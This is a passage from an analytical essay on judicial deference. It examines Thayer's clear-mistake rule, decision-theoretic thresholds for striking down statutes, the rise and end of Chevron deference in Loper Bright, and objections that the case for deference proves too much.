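Two judges can apply the clear-mistake rule faithfully to the ban on true reports about insolvent banks and reach opposite results. One is an originalist who believes that in 1791 the freedom of speech was mainly freedom from licensing before publication. She is 95 percent sure that Congress may punish the journalist afterwards, so she upholds the ban. The other follows modern precedent, under which the Supreme Court has usually refused to let the government punish truthful reports on public matters. He is 95 percent sure that the ban is invalid, so he strikes it down. The rule does not reduce their disagreement, because each judge finds the answer clear.

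The second judge's figure of 95 percent holds only if his theory is correct. Suppose he is only 70 percent sure of that, and thinks the chance that the ban is invalid is 20 percent if he is wrong. His overall confidence that the ban is invalid is then 0.7 × 95 plus 0.3 × 20, or about 73 percent, and with a threshold of 90 percent he should uphold it. To strike it down he would have to be at least 93 percent sure of his theory of interpretation, and few judges have good grounds for that much confidence.

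Thayer did not address whether doubt about which interpretive theory is right can stop a mistake from being clear. If judges defer because they are unreliable, this doubt should count, since choosing the wrong theory is one of the most serious mistakes they can make. But a court that counted it would strike down very little outside the cases where all the main theories agree. Most judges ask only whether the answer is clear by their own method, so the rule restrains them less than its wording suggests. Smith wants to keep interpretation and deference apart partly so that theorists cannot present a preference for restraint as a claim about what the text means.

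### Certainty and agreement

Thayer's phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" concerns the judge's own state of mind, while "not open to rational question" concerns what other people could think. Richard Re separates these ideas in *Clarity Doctrines*. Clarity as certainty depends on how confident the deciding court is, while clarity as predictability depends on how likely other interpreters are to reach the same answer. An answer may be certain without being predictable, as when an expert is sure of the solution to a mathematical puzzle that most people who try it fail to solve.

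Both versions tend to go wrong in practice. Re observes that judges usually think their views are not just correct but clearly correct, so under a test of certainty they can end up deciding only who has the better argument. The judges in the example of 1,000 statutes were overconfident in this way. A test of predictability can instead become too strict, as courts look for ever closer agreement. Re's example is qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

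Gary Lawson also argues in *Time, Institutions, and Adjudication* (2015) that how much of the constitution is clear depends on the standard of certainty. The amount ranges from virtually nothing, if the standard is high enough, to virtually everything, if a reading only has to be better than the available alternatives. A judge who says only that she enforces clear text therefore hasn't indicated how often she will strike down statutes.

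Re thinks percentages are a misleading way to describe how clear a mistake is, and he notes that judicial opinions almost never use them. "Ninety percent clear" could describe how the arguments add up, the odds that the judge would keep her view if she learned everything relevant, or the share of qualified lawyers who would agree with her. The threshold formula uses the probability that the statute is invalid, which isn't exactly any of these. Nine lawyers in ten may agree because they studied under the same teachers, and a judge may be certain to keep her view only because she is stubborn. Re's criticism is a good reason not to write "90 percent" into a legal test, but a judge still has to decide how much doubt is too much.

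### Studying the text first

John McGinnis, in *The Duty of Clarity*, accepts that courts should strike down a statute only if it plainly contradicts the constitution, but he rejects Thayer's version of the rule as extreme. His evidence is that founding-era judges said they would refuse to enforce a statute only if the violation was manifest, but also worked hard to find out what doubtful provisions meant. Law & Liberty's *Clarifying Judicial Restraint* gives the example of James Iredell, an early justice known for deference, who nonetheless wrote of canvassing "every consideration" and making difficult judgements. On McGinnis's account, a judge must use all the legal methods that might settle the meaning before asking whether the violation is clear.

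Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* attributes the difference between Thayer's and the founders' views of unclear text to the philosopher John Austin, whose work became influential between the founding and Thayer's time. Austin thought that legal language is often incurably indefinite, so judges who apply it make law. If Thayer believed this, he had reason to treat unclear text as a range of choices for the legislature. The founders thought that judges could usually discover the meaning of such a text, and they wanted clarity as a check on judicial passion.

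The banking statute's other defect shows what difference this makes. The judge was 75 percent sure that Congress could not deny the journalist a jury, which was not enough to strike the provision down under Thayer's rule. McGinnis's judge consults the colonial records, which might leave her 97 percent sure or only 40 percent sure. If 75 percent was a sensible starting point, it must equal the average of those two figures weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so she must give the first outcome a chance of about 61 percent. About six times in ten, then, she strikes down a provision that Thayer's judge would have upheld.

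McGinnis is a little unfair to Thayer in claiming that his test involves no such research. Article IV of the Constitution requires the federal government to protect the states against "domestic Violence". In 1787 the phrase referred to riots and rebellions, but a modern reader could think it covers assaults within families. A judge who never looked into its history might uphold a statute on that reading, which no informed person could accept. Thayer's judge needs to do enough research to know which readings are rational. She can stop once she finds one that supports the statute, whereas McGinnis's judge has to keep researching.

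Whether a judge should do more research before deciding that a mistake is clear depends on how well judges use what they find. The Supreme Court read a great deal of legislative history in *Holy Trinity* and misunderstood it, and Heiner's work suggests that a fallible reader can do worse with more material. Research also tends to raise confidence whether or not it raises accuracy, particularly if the judge stops reading when she feels sure. McGinnis's rule is better than Thayer's if legal methods settle most doubtful provisions. If they mainly supply each side with better arguments, McGinnis's rule allows judges to wrongly strike down more laws and gives them more reason to feel certain when they do.

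Doerfler (2023), in *How Clear Is "Clear"?*, distinguishes evidence rules, which govern when a court may look beyond the text, from decision rules, which govern what it does with any remaining doubt. McGinnis disagrees with Thayer mostly about evidence. Like Thayer, he lets the legislature give content to a provision that is still vague after every legal method has failed to clarify it.

### Higher stakes

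So far the required level of certainty has been the same in every case. *High-Stakes Interpretation*, an earlier article by Doerfler (2018), argues that it should rise with the stakes. Suppose Jane often takes a train and has checked its timetable. If she is in no hurry, she can reasonably say she knows that the train arrives at seven. If being late would be a disaster, the same evidence no longer seems enough, and she ought to check again. Philosophers disagree about why people speak this way, but most accept that someone needs better evidence to act on a belief when the stakes are higher.

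Doerfler takes "the text is clear" to mean roughly "we know what the text means". If so, the same words can be clear in a minor case and unclear in a major one, and a court that finds ambiguity only when the consequences are serious need not be dishonest. Vermeule once joked, less charitably, that there are two Supreme Courts, with "constrained legalism October through May, and then a free-for-all" when the biggest decisions come out.

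This argument is incomplete, because high stakes raise the threshold, (S + C)/(S + U), only if they increase S, the loss from a wrongful strike, by a larger proportion than U, the loss from a wrongful uphold. If both losses become a hundred times larger and C is zero, the threshold does not change. Jane should check because arriving late is much worse for her than making a telephone call, not simply because the meeting is important.

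Disruption can raise the level of certainty a judge should require. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the challengers' reading of the Affordable Care Act would have ended insurance subsidies for millions of people, and the Court rejected it even though the dissent thought the text plainly supported it. If the two errors are equally bad and upsetting an existing programme does half as much harm as either, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 percent. But where a statute carries a jail sentence, U, the loss from wrongly upholding it, may be the larger loss, and the judge should need less certainty to strike it down.

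A fixed threshold is therefore a compromise between cases that call for different ones. Letting it vary would fit the stakes better, but it would also let a judge reach the result she wants by calling a case important whenever the text was inconvenient. Doerfler's evidence on criminal law suggests that courts do not vary it consistently. Under the rule of lenity, courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), a sentencing law listed three kinds of earlier offence and ended with "involving a minor or ward". The justices disagreed about whether those words applied to all three or only the last. Justice Elena Kagan compared the list to a request for "a house, condo, or apartment in New York", which nobody would satisfy with a condo in Maryland. Frank Easterbrook, a judge known for close attention to text, later said that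 he had no idea who was right. The majority still found the text clear enough to rule for the government, even though a longer prison sentence was at stake.

Doerfler also doubts that his argument explains constitutional cases. Courts apply the First Amendment to the whole government although its text names only Congress, so he thinks they are not trying to read the words closely. He adds in a footnote that the high stakes of judicial review seem to favour Thayer's approach. That follows only if striking down a statute is more dangerous than upholding it, and Fallon and Thayer's followers disagree about whether it is.

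### Other judges' votes

A judge who wants to check her own certainty can look at her colleagues. Posner and Vermeule (2016), in *The Votes of Other Judges*, contrast two ways of voting on a court. A judge may act as if she sat alone and consider only the legal sources and the lawyers' arguments. Or she may also treat the other judges' votes as information, since they have studied the same sources. (This Posner is Eric, a law professor and Richard's son.)

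Suppose nine judges are each right 70 percent of the time, judge independently, and report their first impressions honestly. Opposing votes cancel, so a five-to-four vote provides only as much evidence as one judge's opinion. The table shows how likely a statute is to be invalid after different votes, depending on how common invalid statutes are.

| Votes to strike down | Chance of invalidity if half of such statutes are invalid | Chance if one in ten is invalid |
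|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 70% | 21% |
| 6 to 3 | 93% | 59% |
| 7 to 2 | 99% | 88% |
| 8 to 1 | 99.7% | 98% |
| 9 to 0 | 99.95% | 99.6% |

On these assumptions, a mistake is not clear if the judges split five to four, however certain the five feel, so all five should vote to uphold. Judges who influence one another provide less information than the table indicates, so even a seven-to-two vote may leave considerable doubt.

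Posner and Vermeule first proposed their idea in a pair of blog posts. They imagined five justices who think a statute's purpose clearly points one way and four who think its ordinary meaning clearly points the other, and suggested that if reasonable people can disagree about method, perhaps all nine should call the statute ambiguous. In *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar William Baude objected that a vote is informative only to judges who share the relevant parts of the voter's approach, so a textualist learns nothing from the fact that her purposivist colleagues are still purposivists.

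Vermeule answered that the approaches overlap. A judge who cares most about purpose still reads the text, so her vote may be some evidence of its ordinary meaning. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trying to clarify the relevance of judicial disagreement*, Baude called the proposal intriguing but unproven. He noted that Vermeule's own work recommends ignoring information that is too noisy to be worth the trouble. He also noticed that Vermeule had misread how confident he was, a difficulty for a proposal that depends on judges reporting their confidence accurately.

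Baude's objection greatly changes the arithmetic. If five judges share a method and the four dissenters would have voted as they did whatever the text said, only the five votes count, and the chance of invalidity in the first column rises from 70 to 99 percent. A narrow majority can then be right to call the mistake clear. But each judge in the majority needs a reason other than the dissenters' disagreement with her to think their votes are uninformative. She should also ask whether her four allies would have voted as they did whatever the text said, since their agreement would then be uninformative too.

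Thayer's other description is harder to satisfy. If a mistake is clear only when it is not open to rational question, four dissenting justices are fairly good evidence that it isn't clear. Holmes used such a test in *Lochner*, a five-to-four decision. He would have upheld the limit on bakers' hours unless a rational and fair person would have to admit that it infringed fundamental principles. Taken literally, this test lets a single rational dissenter save any statute, so it is stricter than the supermajority rules of Nebraska and North Dakota. By contrast, a juror who is sure of a defendant's guilt should think again when another juror disagrees, but she need not give up her view.

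### Forty years of *Chevron*

American courts have tried a similar rule on a large scale, deferring to government agencies rather than to the legislature. In *Chevron* (1984), the Environmental Protection Agency had let a factory count all its smokestacks as one "stationary source" of pollution, so that it could add a new smokestack if it cut emissions from another. The Supreme Court upheld this as a reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and lower courts then had to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of other unclear statutes. Courts cited the decision more than 18,000 times in forty years (Craig 2025, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*).

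*Chevron* deference rested largely on institutional capacity. Vermeule (2024), in *The Deference Dilemma*, points to statutes that forbid an "unreasonable risk" to health or require the "best system of emission reduction". Legal training does not help a judge decide what such phrases require, whereas agencies employ specialists and answer to an elected President. Deference also spared the Supreme Court from resolving conflicts between lower courts that read the same statute differently. Some judges also knew their limits, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, reportedly told his colleagues, "When I am confused, I go with the agency."

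*Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) set out a softer alternative, in which courts give an agency's view weight according to its power to persuade. Vermeule thinks this doesn't help a judge who lacks expertise in the subject, because experts disagree and she would need that expertise to decide which of them is persuasive.

The weak point of *Chevron* was the word "unclear". Antonin Scalia remarked that judges who often find a statute's meaning apparent are more likely to approve of *Chevron*, since for them it seldom applies. Doerfler adds that the evidence judges require should depend on which mistake they fear. Someone who worries about judges making environmental policy should demand strong evidence before concluding that Congress settled a question, while someone who worries about agencies taking over the work of courts should be slower to conclude that Congress left the question to the agency.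 Neither judge is misapplying the doctrine, but one will defer much more often than the other. Before he became a justice, Brett Kavanaugh argued for cutting back doctrines that depend on clarity because judges have no agreed way to measure it.

Even so, the doctrine seems to have changed results, which suggests that a rule that depends on clarity can affect decisions even if nobody can define clarity. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 percent of them, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the court applied the doctrine than when it did not. Some of this gap may exist because a court that meant to rule against an agency could decide that *Chevron* did not apply.

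### Why the Court ended it

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *The Supreme Court Versus the Construction Zone* (Showalter 2025) recounts that Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the constitutional role of judges, which *Marbury* describes as saying what the law is, and on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court reviewing an agency "shall decide all relevant questions of law". He wrote that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading and that no other reading is permissible. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the law sometimes does not settle the question, leaving a policy choice that agencies should make. The majority replied that interpreting a difficult text is still interpretation.

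These grounds do little to weaken the decision-theoretic argument. Even if every statute has a best reading, judges can still be bad at finding it, and the majority did not base its decision on a comparison of error rates. If Roberts was right, Thayer was wrong to suggest in places that the constitution permits whatever is rational. The case for deference would then depend on Thayer's other account, in which a court upholds a statute that may be invalid because the court cannot be sure that it is.

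The argument from *Marbury* could also apply to Thayer's rule, since it concerns judges' duty to use their own judgement. The argument from the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, because that statute governs the review of agencies, not of Congress. Showalter also reports that in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), a gun case, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett wrote separately that original understanding or law, rather than policy, governs even where the constitution's text is vague. Judges who hold this view can still defer when they are uncertain, but they are unlikely to see vagueness itself as a reason to defer.

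The Court was also concerned that *Chevron* let agencies change their positions with each administration, leaving people unable to plan. But Lisa Bressman and Kevin Stack found that agencies rarely reversed a position once a court had upheld it under *Chevron*, according to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. If that holds generally, deference did less harm to stability than its critics thought.

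### What has happened since

Shortly before the decision, Vermeule suggested that the Court might abolish deference in name and restore it in substance. He offered this as an interesting possibility, not a firm prediction. A court can read a statute for itself and conclude that the best reading gives the agency a choice. The agency's choice then stands if it is reasonable, much as before, but the court decides whether each statute gives the agency a choice instead of presuming that all of them do. Vermeule called this "de novo deference" ("de novo" means "afresh").

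A panellist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that courts no longer defer to an agency because it has a general power to make rules, but can defer when its power involves some discretion. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) found that appeals courts differ on how much weight to give agencies under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944).

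Agencies do appear to lose more often. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, reviewed the decisions for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports regulation. The group's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* reports that agencies won 57 percent of the disputes over their statutory authority in the fourteen months after *Loper Bright*, down from about 70 percent under *Chevron*, and that courts followed no single framework. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) accepts these figures but treats the decline as a sign that judges are doing their job. Government lawyers describe less of a change. One told a conference that win rates had been "pretty consistent", and another said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, as Lucero (2026) reports in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper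 Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*. The 57 percent figure is consistent with the second claim, but the drop from about 70 percent contradicts the first.

In Barnett and Walker's study, courts applied *Chevron* to 77 percent of the interpretations. Agencies won 71 percent of the time overall and did nearly 25 points better with *Chevron* than without it, so they must have won about 52 percent of the time without it. If ending the doctrine had made every case like the ones decided without it, the success rate would have fallen by about 19 points. It fell by 13 or 14, which is consistent with courts still deferring to some extent under another name. The comparison is crude, because the cases differ, challengers may now bring weaker claims in the hope of winning, and agencies may have become more careful.

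These figures don't show whether judges now make fewer mistakes, because the additional losses behind the fall from 71 to 57 percent could be readings that Congress never authorised or sound readings that judges failed to understand. The figures do suggest that a rule of deference can affect a substantial minority of cases, even when judges disagree about what triggers it.

### Making exceptions

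By the time the Court ended *Chevron*, courts had also made exceptions to it for less formal agency decisions and for questions of great economic and political significance. The second exception became the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for an extraordinary measure. Each exception had a reason, but each also gave judges a new threshold question to dispute.

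Mark Tushnet explains in *First-, Second-, and Third-Order Reasons in Legal Institutions, with First Amendment Examples* why this tends to happen. He imagines a supreme court that reviews police chiefs' decisions on permits for demonstrations. The court notices that the chiefs make many mistakes when they consider how a hostile crowd might react. It orders them to ignore the crowd's reaction, even though it is relevant, because they will then make fewer mistakes overall. Then the court hears a case in which following the rule plainly led to the wrong result.

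The court can make an exception, but it has no experience of how police chiefs will apply one. Some will invent further exceptions by analogy, and others will decide that the exception depends on the kind of demonstration. The exception will also produce mistakes that call for qualifications. Eventually the police chiefs will be weighing everything again, which the rule was meant to prevent. If the court makes no exception, it must affirm a decision it knows is wrong, and Tushnet thinks most judges lack the "nerves of steel" to do this more than occasionally. Justice Anthony Kennedy showed such nerves in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), when he voted to protect a man who had burned the American flag and wrote that he disliked the result.

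Tushnet's court is controlling other officials, while a judge who follows Thayer is restraining herself, but the temptation to make exceptions is much the same, or stronger, since no higher court will correct an exception the Supreme Court makes for itself. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the justices upheld a ban on shipping a milk substitute and endorsed a strong presumption that economic laws are valid. A footnote suggested that the presumption might be weaker for laws that violate specific prohibitions, obstruct the political process or target isolated minorities. Over the following decades, the Court built much of its modern case law on rights in those three areas.

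In the example of 1,000 statutes, a sensible exception to the clear-mistake rule can lose its benefit if judges extend it even slightly. Suppose 200 of the statutes restrict voting or burden minorities, and 70 of these are invalid, compared with 30 of the 800 ordinary statutes. If the court applies full review to the 200 and the clear-mistake rule to the rest, and the two errors are equally bad, its total loss falls from 78 to about 73. But if judges extend the exception to about 30 ordinary statutes, the entire gain disappears, because full review wrongly strikes down so many valid laws. If wrongly upholding a statute is twice as bad as wrongly striking one down, the exception reduces the loss by much more, and judges could extend it to nearly 230 ordinary statutes before the gain disappeared.

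Tushnet admits that he cannot prove exceptions usually fail, and relies on his sense of how they have fared in many areas of law. His argument is strongest against exceptions that a court invents for a single sympathetic case, as when a judge who has upheld statutes under Thayer's rule strikes one down because it sends a journalist to jail. An exception for voting laws, of the kind Ely wanted, is less vulnerable to it, because the court can define the exception in advance and learn from decades of cases how it works. A later court may still broaden the definition of a voting law. Tushnet notes that a new judge whose overall judgements differ from her predecessor's has no reason to keep the rules her predecessor designed.

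## Testing whether the argument proves too much

Judges make exceptions to a rule of deference when it leads to results they cannot accept, and critics cite those results as reasons to reject the rule. An argument proves too much if it would also establish something false or absurd. The case for deference is open to this charge because everyone who might decide a constitutional question is fallible. A defender can answer by finding a premise that holds for judges reading vague clauses but fails in the absurd case, and must then support that premise with evidence.

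### Trusting judges with clear text

If judges are too unreliable to apply "equal protection", they may also be too unreliable to apply the rest of the constitution, or to decide which parts of it are clear. Siegel points out that Vermeule's judges would still have to rule on clarity, a question that divided the Supreme Court five to four in *Zuni*. His point supports the objection, though he does not use it to argue that review should end. The Heritage Foundation's *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers* similarly complains that no definitive guide separates clear from ambiguous language in statutes and that judges go largely by instinct.

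One reply is that judges' reliability depends on the question, since a judge who misunderstands what equality requires can still read that the President must be at least thirty-five. But this reply works only if judges can tell clear provisions from vague ones, and small errors in doing so matter a great deal if most claims rest on vague provisions.

Suppose courts hear 1,000 challenges to statutes, 100 under clear provisions and 900 under open-ended ones, and judges classify 90 percent of each kind correctly. They will treat 180 challenges as resting on clear text, but half of those will actually rest on open-ended text. Suppose also that courts strike down the same share of statutes in each half, and that they are right to do so 95 percent of the time under clear provisions and 50 percent of the time under open-ended ones. Across the 180 challenges, 72.5 percent of the decisions to strike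 down a statute will then be right. Ignoring litigation costs, enforcing text that judges classify as clear does more good than harm unless wrongly striking down a statute is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly upholding one. If judges classified every challenge correctly, that threshold would be 19 times.

The clear-text rule can therefore be justified even if courts make a fair number of mistakes in sorting clear provisions from unclear ones. But its premise has the most support in cases that courts rarely have to decide. Nobody tries to make a thirty-year-old President, for example, and legislatures tend to test provisions whose application lawyers dispute. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a power that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. The majority thought the Constitution's lawmaking procedure plainly ruled this out. Justice Byron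 White dissented, arguing that the text did not settle the matter and that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 similar provisions.

Clear text is not always easy to apply either. The Sherman Antitrust Act outlaws "every contract" in restraint of trade, but all contracts restrain the parties, so the Supreme Court has said that the act cannot mean what it says. A judge who enforces clear text has to notice such cases or cause a great deal of trouble. Siegel adds that looking beyond the text sometimes saves effort. In *Pepper v. Hart*, the British case on parliamentary debates, the judges found two readings of a tax statute evenly balanced until they looked at the debates, which settled the question.

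*No Frills Textualism*, Eskridge's (2006) review of Vermeule's book, traced the earlier history of the book's cost-benefit argument. Vermeule had criticised Eskridge, who favours letting courts update old statutes, for not considering how often they would update them wrongly. Eskridge had already answered a similar argument from Scalia in 1998. According to Siegel, Eskridge pointed to the burdens that strict reading creates outside the courts. When a court follows plain text to a foolish result, Congress has to spend time correcting it, and everyone else has to live with it until then.

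A different reply gives up the claim that judges are good at finding what clear text means. *Faces of Formalism* (Pojanowski 2026) distinguishes a formalism of authority, which keeps to the original sources of law, from a formalism of method, which constrains judges through predictable rules. According to a Jotwell review of the article, Vermeule's literal reading of each clause shows how far the formalism of method can be taken. It tolerates some drift from what lawmakers chose because settled law is valuable in itself. On this view, judges can enforce clear text even if they are mediocre historians, as long as people can predict what they will do.

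This reply assumes that settlement is worth the drift. That is plausible for the date on which a President's term ends, where almost any fixed answer will do. It is less plausible for the clause requiring jury trials for "all Crimes". Reading that clause literally, as the predictable method requires, would unsettle the law by upsetting the exception for petty offences, which courts and legislatures have relied on for generations.

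### Everyone is fallible

Legislators and officials also make mistakes, so doubt about judges might seem to require every institution to defer to every other. Goradia extends Vermeule's pessimism about judges to administrators, and concludes that uncertainty is a reason for judges to keep interpreting statutes. The Constitutionalist's *Is Judicial Deference Principled?* (2021) argues that calls for deference often idealise how democratic legislatures are, just as defenders of strong courts often imagine an ideal judge like Dworkin's Hercules.

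Vermeule calls it a "nirvana fallacy" to compare ideal courts with real legislatures, but he must also avoid comparing real courts with ideal legislatures. In 2002, he gave examples of cases in which judges, like elected officials, had interests of their own. One was about a statute on judges' pay, another was about the Violence Against Women Act, which Chief Justice William Rehnquist had lobbied against before Congress passed it, and a third was *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which affected who would choose the justices' future colleagues.

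A defender of Thayer's rule can best answer the charge that the argument proves too much by saying that fallible people need not all defer. Somebody has to decide, and by the time a statute reaches a court, the legislature already has. The court offers a second look, which has drawbacks, so the question is whether it improves the result enough to outweigh them.

Yet this reply also counts against other second looks. The Senate reconsiders bills that the House has passed, which takes time, and nobody has measured whether this makes laws better on balance. Nebraska has managed with a single legislative chamber since 1937. If known drawbacks and unknown benefits are enough to justify ending most judicial review, they seem enough to justify ending the Senate. Vermeule can answer that the constitution expressly creates the Senate, whereas judges inferred their power to refuse to apply statutes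 and have some choice about how to use it. That distinction is reasonable for an American judge, but it would not help someone writing a new constitution, who would have to decide whether second looks are worthwhile without knowing their net value.

Mutual deference can also make both institutions worse at catching constitutional defects. Vermeule imagines legislators who take less care because they expect judges to catch their mistakes, and judges who take less care because they trust the legislators. Suppose each institution judges independently and would notice 70 percent of defects when working carefully. Together they would notice 91 percent. If each relaxes and notices only 40 percent, together they notice 64 percent, fewer than one careful institution would notice alone. Vermeule adds that the effect may go the other way, because people sometimes do better work when they expect it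 to be reviewed.

A rule that requires only courts to defer at least makes clear who is responsible for constitutional judgments. But it improves decisions only if the legislature then considers the constitutional questions itself, and Congress may not be set up to do that. Elizabeth Garrett and Vermeule addressed this problem in a 2001 article on the design of a "Thayerian Congress".

The reply to the charge of universal deference therefore depends on the legislature being roughly as good as the court, or at least not so much worse that a second look does more good than harm. That is believable for laws on taxes and working hours, but hard to believe when legislators make rules for their own elections. The Constitutionalist's example is a state that restricts voting in the name of election security, with almost no evidence of a security problem. A court that accepts the stated aim without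 question cannot find out whether the real aim was to keep racial minorities from voting.

Vermeule's case for deferring to agencies relies on their expertise and unity. As Siegel reports, he points out that a single agency can give its statute one consistent reading, while many judges have to work towards one slowly. These are good reasons to trust the Environmental Protection Agency on what counts as a source of pollution, but poor reasons to trust it on how much power Congress gave it, because a single agency with a stake in the answer will be consistently biased.

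### Losing the Bill of Rights

Under the clear-text rule, courts would stop enforcing freedom of speech, due process and equal protection. Many people take this as proof that something in the argument is wrong. Vermeule predicted that many readers would find his proposal "beyond the pale". Siegel thinks Vermeule's proposal for statutes might win some supporters but the constitutional one probably will not.

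Sunstein has turned this kind of reaction into a test. Law & Liberty's *Unmooring the Constitution* describes a book in which he lists "fixed points", including the rightness of *Brown* and the constitutionality of both broad grants of power to the executive and regulation of independent campaign spending. He argues that together they currently rule out both originalism and deference as strong as Thayer's. But a court that followed Thayer would probably uphold the grants of power and the spending rules, so of these three points only *Brown* counts against Thayer's rule.

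Vermeule replies by accepting the result. He can add that the Bill of Rights would still bind legislators, and that a person may be certain segregation was wrong without being certain that courts should have had the power to end it. He must also assume that firm beliefs about famous cases are weaker evidence than the steps of his argument.

Suppose a reader thinks the argument is valid and its four independent steps are each 90 percent likely to be true. She should then be at least 66 percent confident in its conclusion. She cannot also be 95 percent sure that courts should have had the power they used in *Brown*, so she has to revise one of these figures.

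There is some reason to revise the figure for *Brown*. The judges did not know how the decision would turn out, as its admirers now do. Southern schools also desegregated very slowly until Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the Court achieved less by itself than admirers sometimes suppose. But this does not show that Congress would have acted as soon without the Court. The argument also includes a much weaker step, the assumption that the unknown benefits and harms of review cancel out. A reader who must reject either that assumption or *Brown* has better grounds for rejecting the assumption.

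The charge of proving too much is less damaging to Thayer's own rule, which lets courts enforce every constitutional clause against plain violations. Whether the rule permits *Brown* depends on what counts as a clear mistake. All nine justices agreed in 1954, which suggests that the mistake was clear, but segregation had seemed reasonable to most of their predecessors and still did to many legislators.

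A fixed point is also persuasive only to people who accept it. *Brown* has very wide support, but many lawyers think that limits on campaign spending violate the First Amendment. If every theorist could add favourite rulings to the list, the test would rule out any theory its user already disliked.

### The judge who chooses the rule

A judge who adopts a rule of deference because she thinks her judgement is poor is relying on that same judgement to adopt it. Siegel comes close to this objection when he complains that Vermeule relies on "armchair" intuition as much as the scholars Vermeule criticises. Siegel is questioning a scholar's confidence about costs, but a judge faces the same difficulty in deciding whether her reasons for doubting her own judgement are sound.

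She can reply that choosing one rule may be easier than choosing thousands of outcomes. A person who knows he shops badly when hungry can sensibly write a list after breakfast. Similarly, a judge can choose a rule before she knows which party it will help, and with time to consult others.

Choosing a rule has to be much easier than deciding cases, though, because a mistake in choosing the rule affects every later case. Suppose a judge makes 40 mistakes when she decides 100 cases on their merits. If she adopts the right rule of deference, she will make only 30, but if she adopts a rule that does not suit her court, she will make 60. She should adopt a rule only if she has more than a two-thirds chance of picking the right one. If she is no better at choosing rules than at deciding cases, she has a 60 percent chance of picking the right one and should expect 42 mistakes, so she would do better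 to keep deciding each case on its merits.

Vermeule's own work casts doubt on the premise that rules are easier to choose. In 2002, he called the number of variables in a full comparison of courts and legislatures "staggering". It is hard for a judge to decide whether a ban on true reports about banks abridges the freedom of speech, but that is a smaller question than whether courts in general should decide such questions. Vermeule makes the larger question easy by considering only the drawbacks that judges can easily gauge, which leaves out most of what matters.

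Vermeule argues that each judge who gives up legislative history saves the legal system a little money, whatever other judges do. Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court in 1986, campaigned against legislative history for decades. Siegel tested Vermeule's claim by searching a database of Supreme Court briefs.

| Years | Briefs by parties | Share citing a House or Senate report |
|---|---|---|
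| 1981–1985 | 4,111 | 32.3% |
| 1991–1995 | 2,510 | 36.1% |
| 2001–2005 | 2,642 | 32.1% |

Lawyers went on citing committee reports because other justices still read them, and a single vote might decide the case. Siegel admits that these data are crude, since they count briefs that cite a report, not the hours lawyers spend on research. And as Vermeule suggested to him, lawyers might well stop citing the reports if eight of the nine justices ignored them. Still, a judge who joined Scalia in ignoring the reports to save litigants money would probably have saved them very little, even though the savings were the one quantity she was supposed to know.

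The same self-doubt can also lead a judge to a different rule, so it isn't enough on its own to justify choosing deference. Goradia shares much of Vermeule's view of how judges go wrong, but his remedy is a fixed sequence of interpretive steps, with courts treating earlier rulings about method as binding. Both proposals constrain a fallible judge, but Goradia's keeps the decision in court, while Vermeule's gives much of it to other institutions.

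Deference can still be consistent, because a judge can believe that she is bad at moral philosophy but good at recognizing her own limits. If she thinks her lack of ability is general, though, she cannot exempt her belief that deference is the remedy. A legislature or a constitutional convention could make the choice for her, as in Nebraska and North Dakota, but its members are fallible too, so they would face the same problem.

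### Leaving things as they are

Abolishing most judicial review in the United States would certainly cause disruption, while the gains are uncertain. If known harms should decide the matter when benefits are unknown, the argument for deference seems to support keeping the system it is used to attack. Vermeule drew this conclusion in 2002. Siegel adds that satisficing also favours the present system unless the alternative is substantially better.

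Applied consistently, this reasoning supports opposite conclusions in different countries. Vermeule observed that Waldron's main concern was to keep judicial review out of Britain. The known drawbacks of change count against introducing it there, but they also count against abandoning it in the United States. Both conclusions can be reasonable, just as it makes sense for the British to keep driving on the left and for Americans to keep driving on the right. But an argument based on the drawbacks of change cannot show whether courts or legislatures protect rights better.

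The yearly cost of litigation may still outweigh the disruption of a one-time transition, and courts may be able to ease that transition. They could phase out enforcement clause by clause, or defer only on statutes passed after a certain date, to give legislators time to adjust.

The case for gradual change assumes that a half-finished reform does little harm, and there are two reasons to doubt this. The figures on briefs suggest that savings may not appear until most judges have changed their practice, and Vermeule worried about how legislators would behave in the meantime. He compared a country in this position to subsistence farmers who cannot adopt a better technology because they would starve before the first harvest. It can therefore be rational to keep a system that is worse than an available alternative.

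The same caution would protect almost any established practice, including bad ones. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against child labour, and it did not overrule that decision until 1941. Some scholars say that judicial review only delays what the country wants until new appointments change the Court's position. Vermeule replied that a delay of a generation is no comfort to those alive at the time of the ruling. Such known harms should count against the present system, though they are easier to identify afterwards.

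He thought judicial review was secure for now because the justices had become too careful to blunder so badly again. As evidence, he noted that on one day in 1996 the Court struck down a Colorado measure that disadvantaged gay people and an excessive award of damages against a car maker, two decisions that pleased different constituencies. But he was unsure of his forecast, and recalled how few professors had expected the Soviet Union to collapse.

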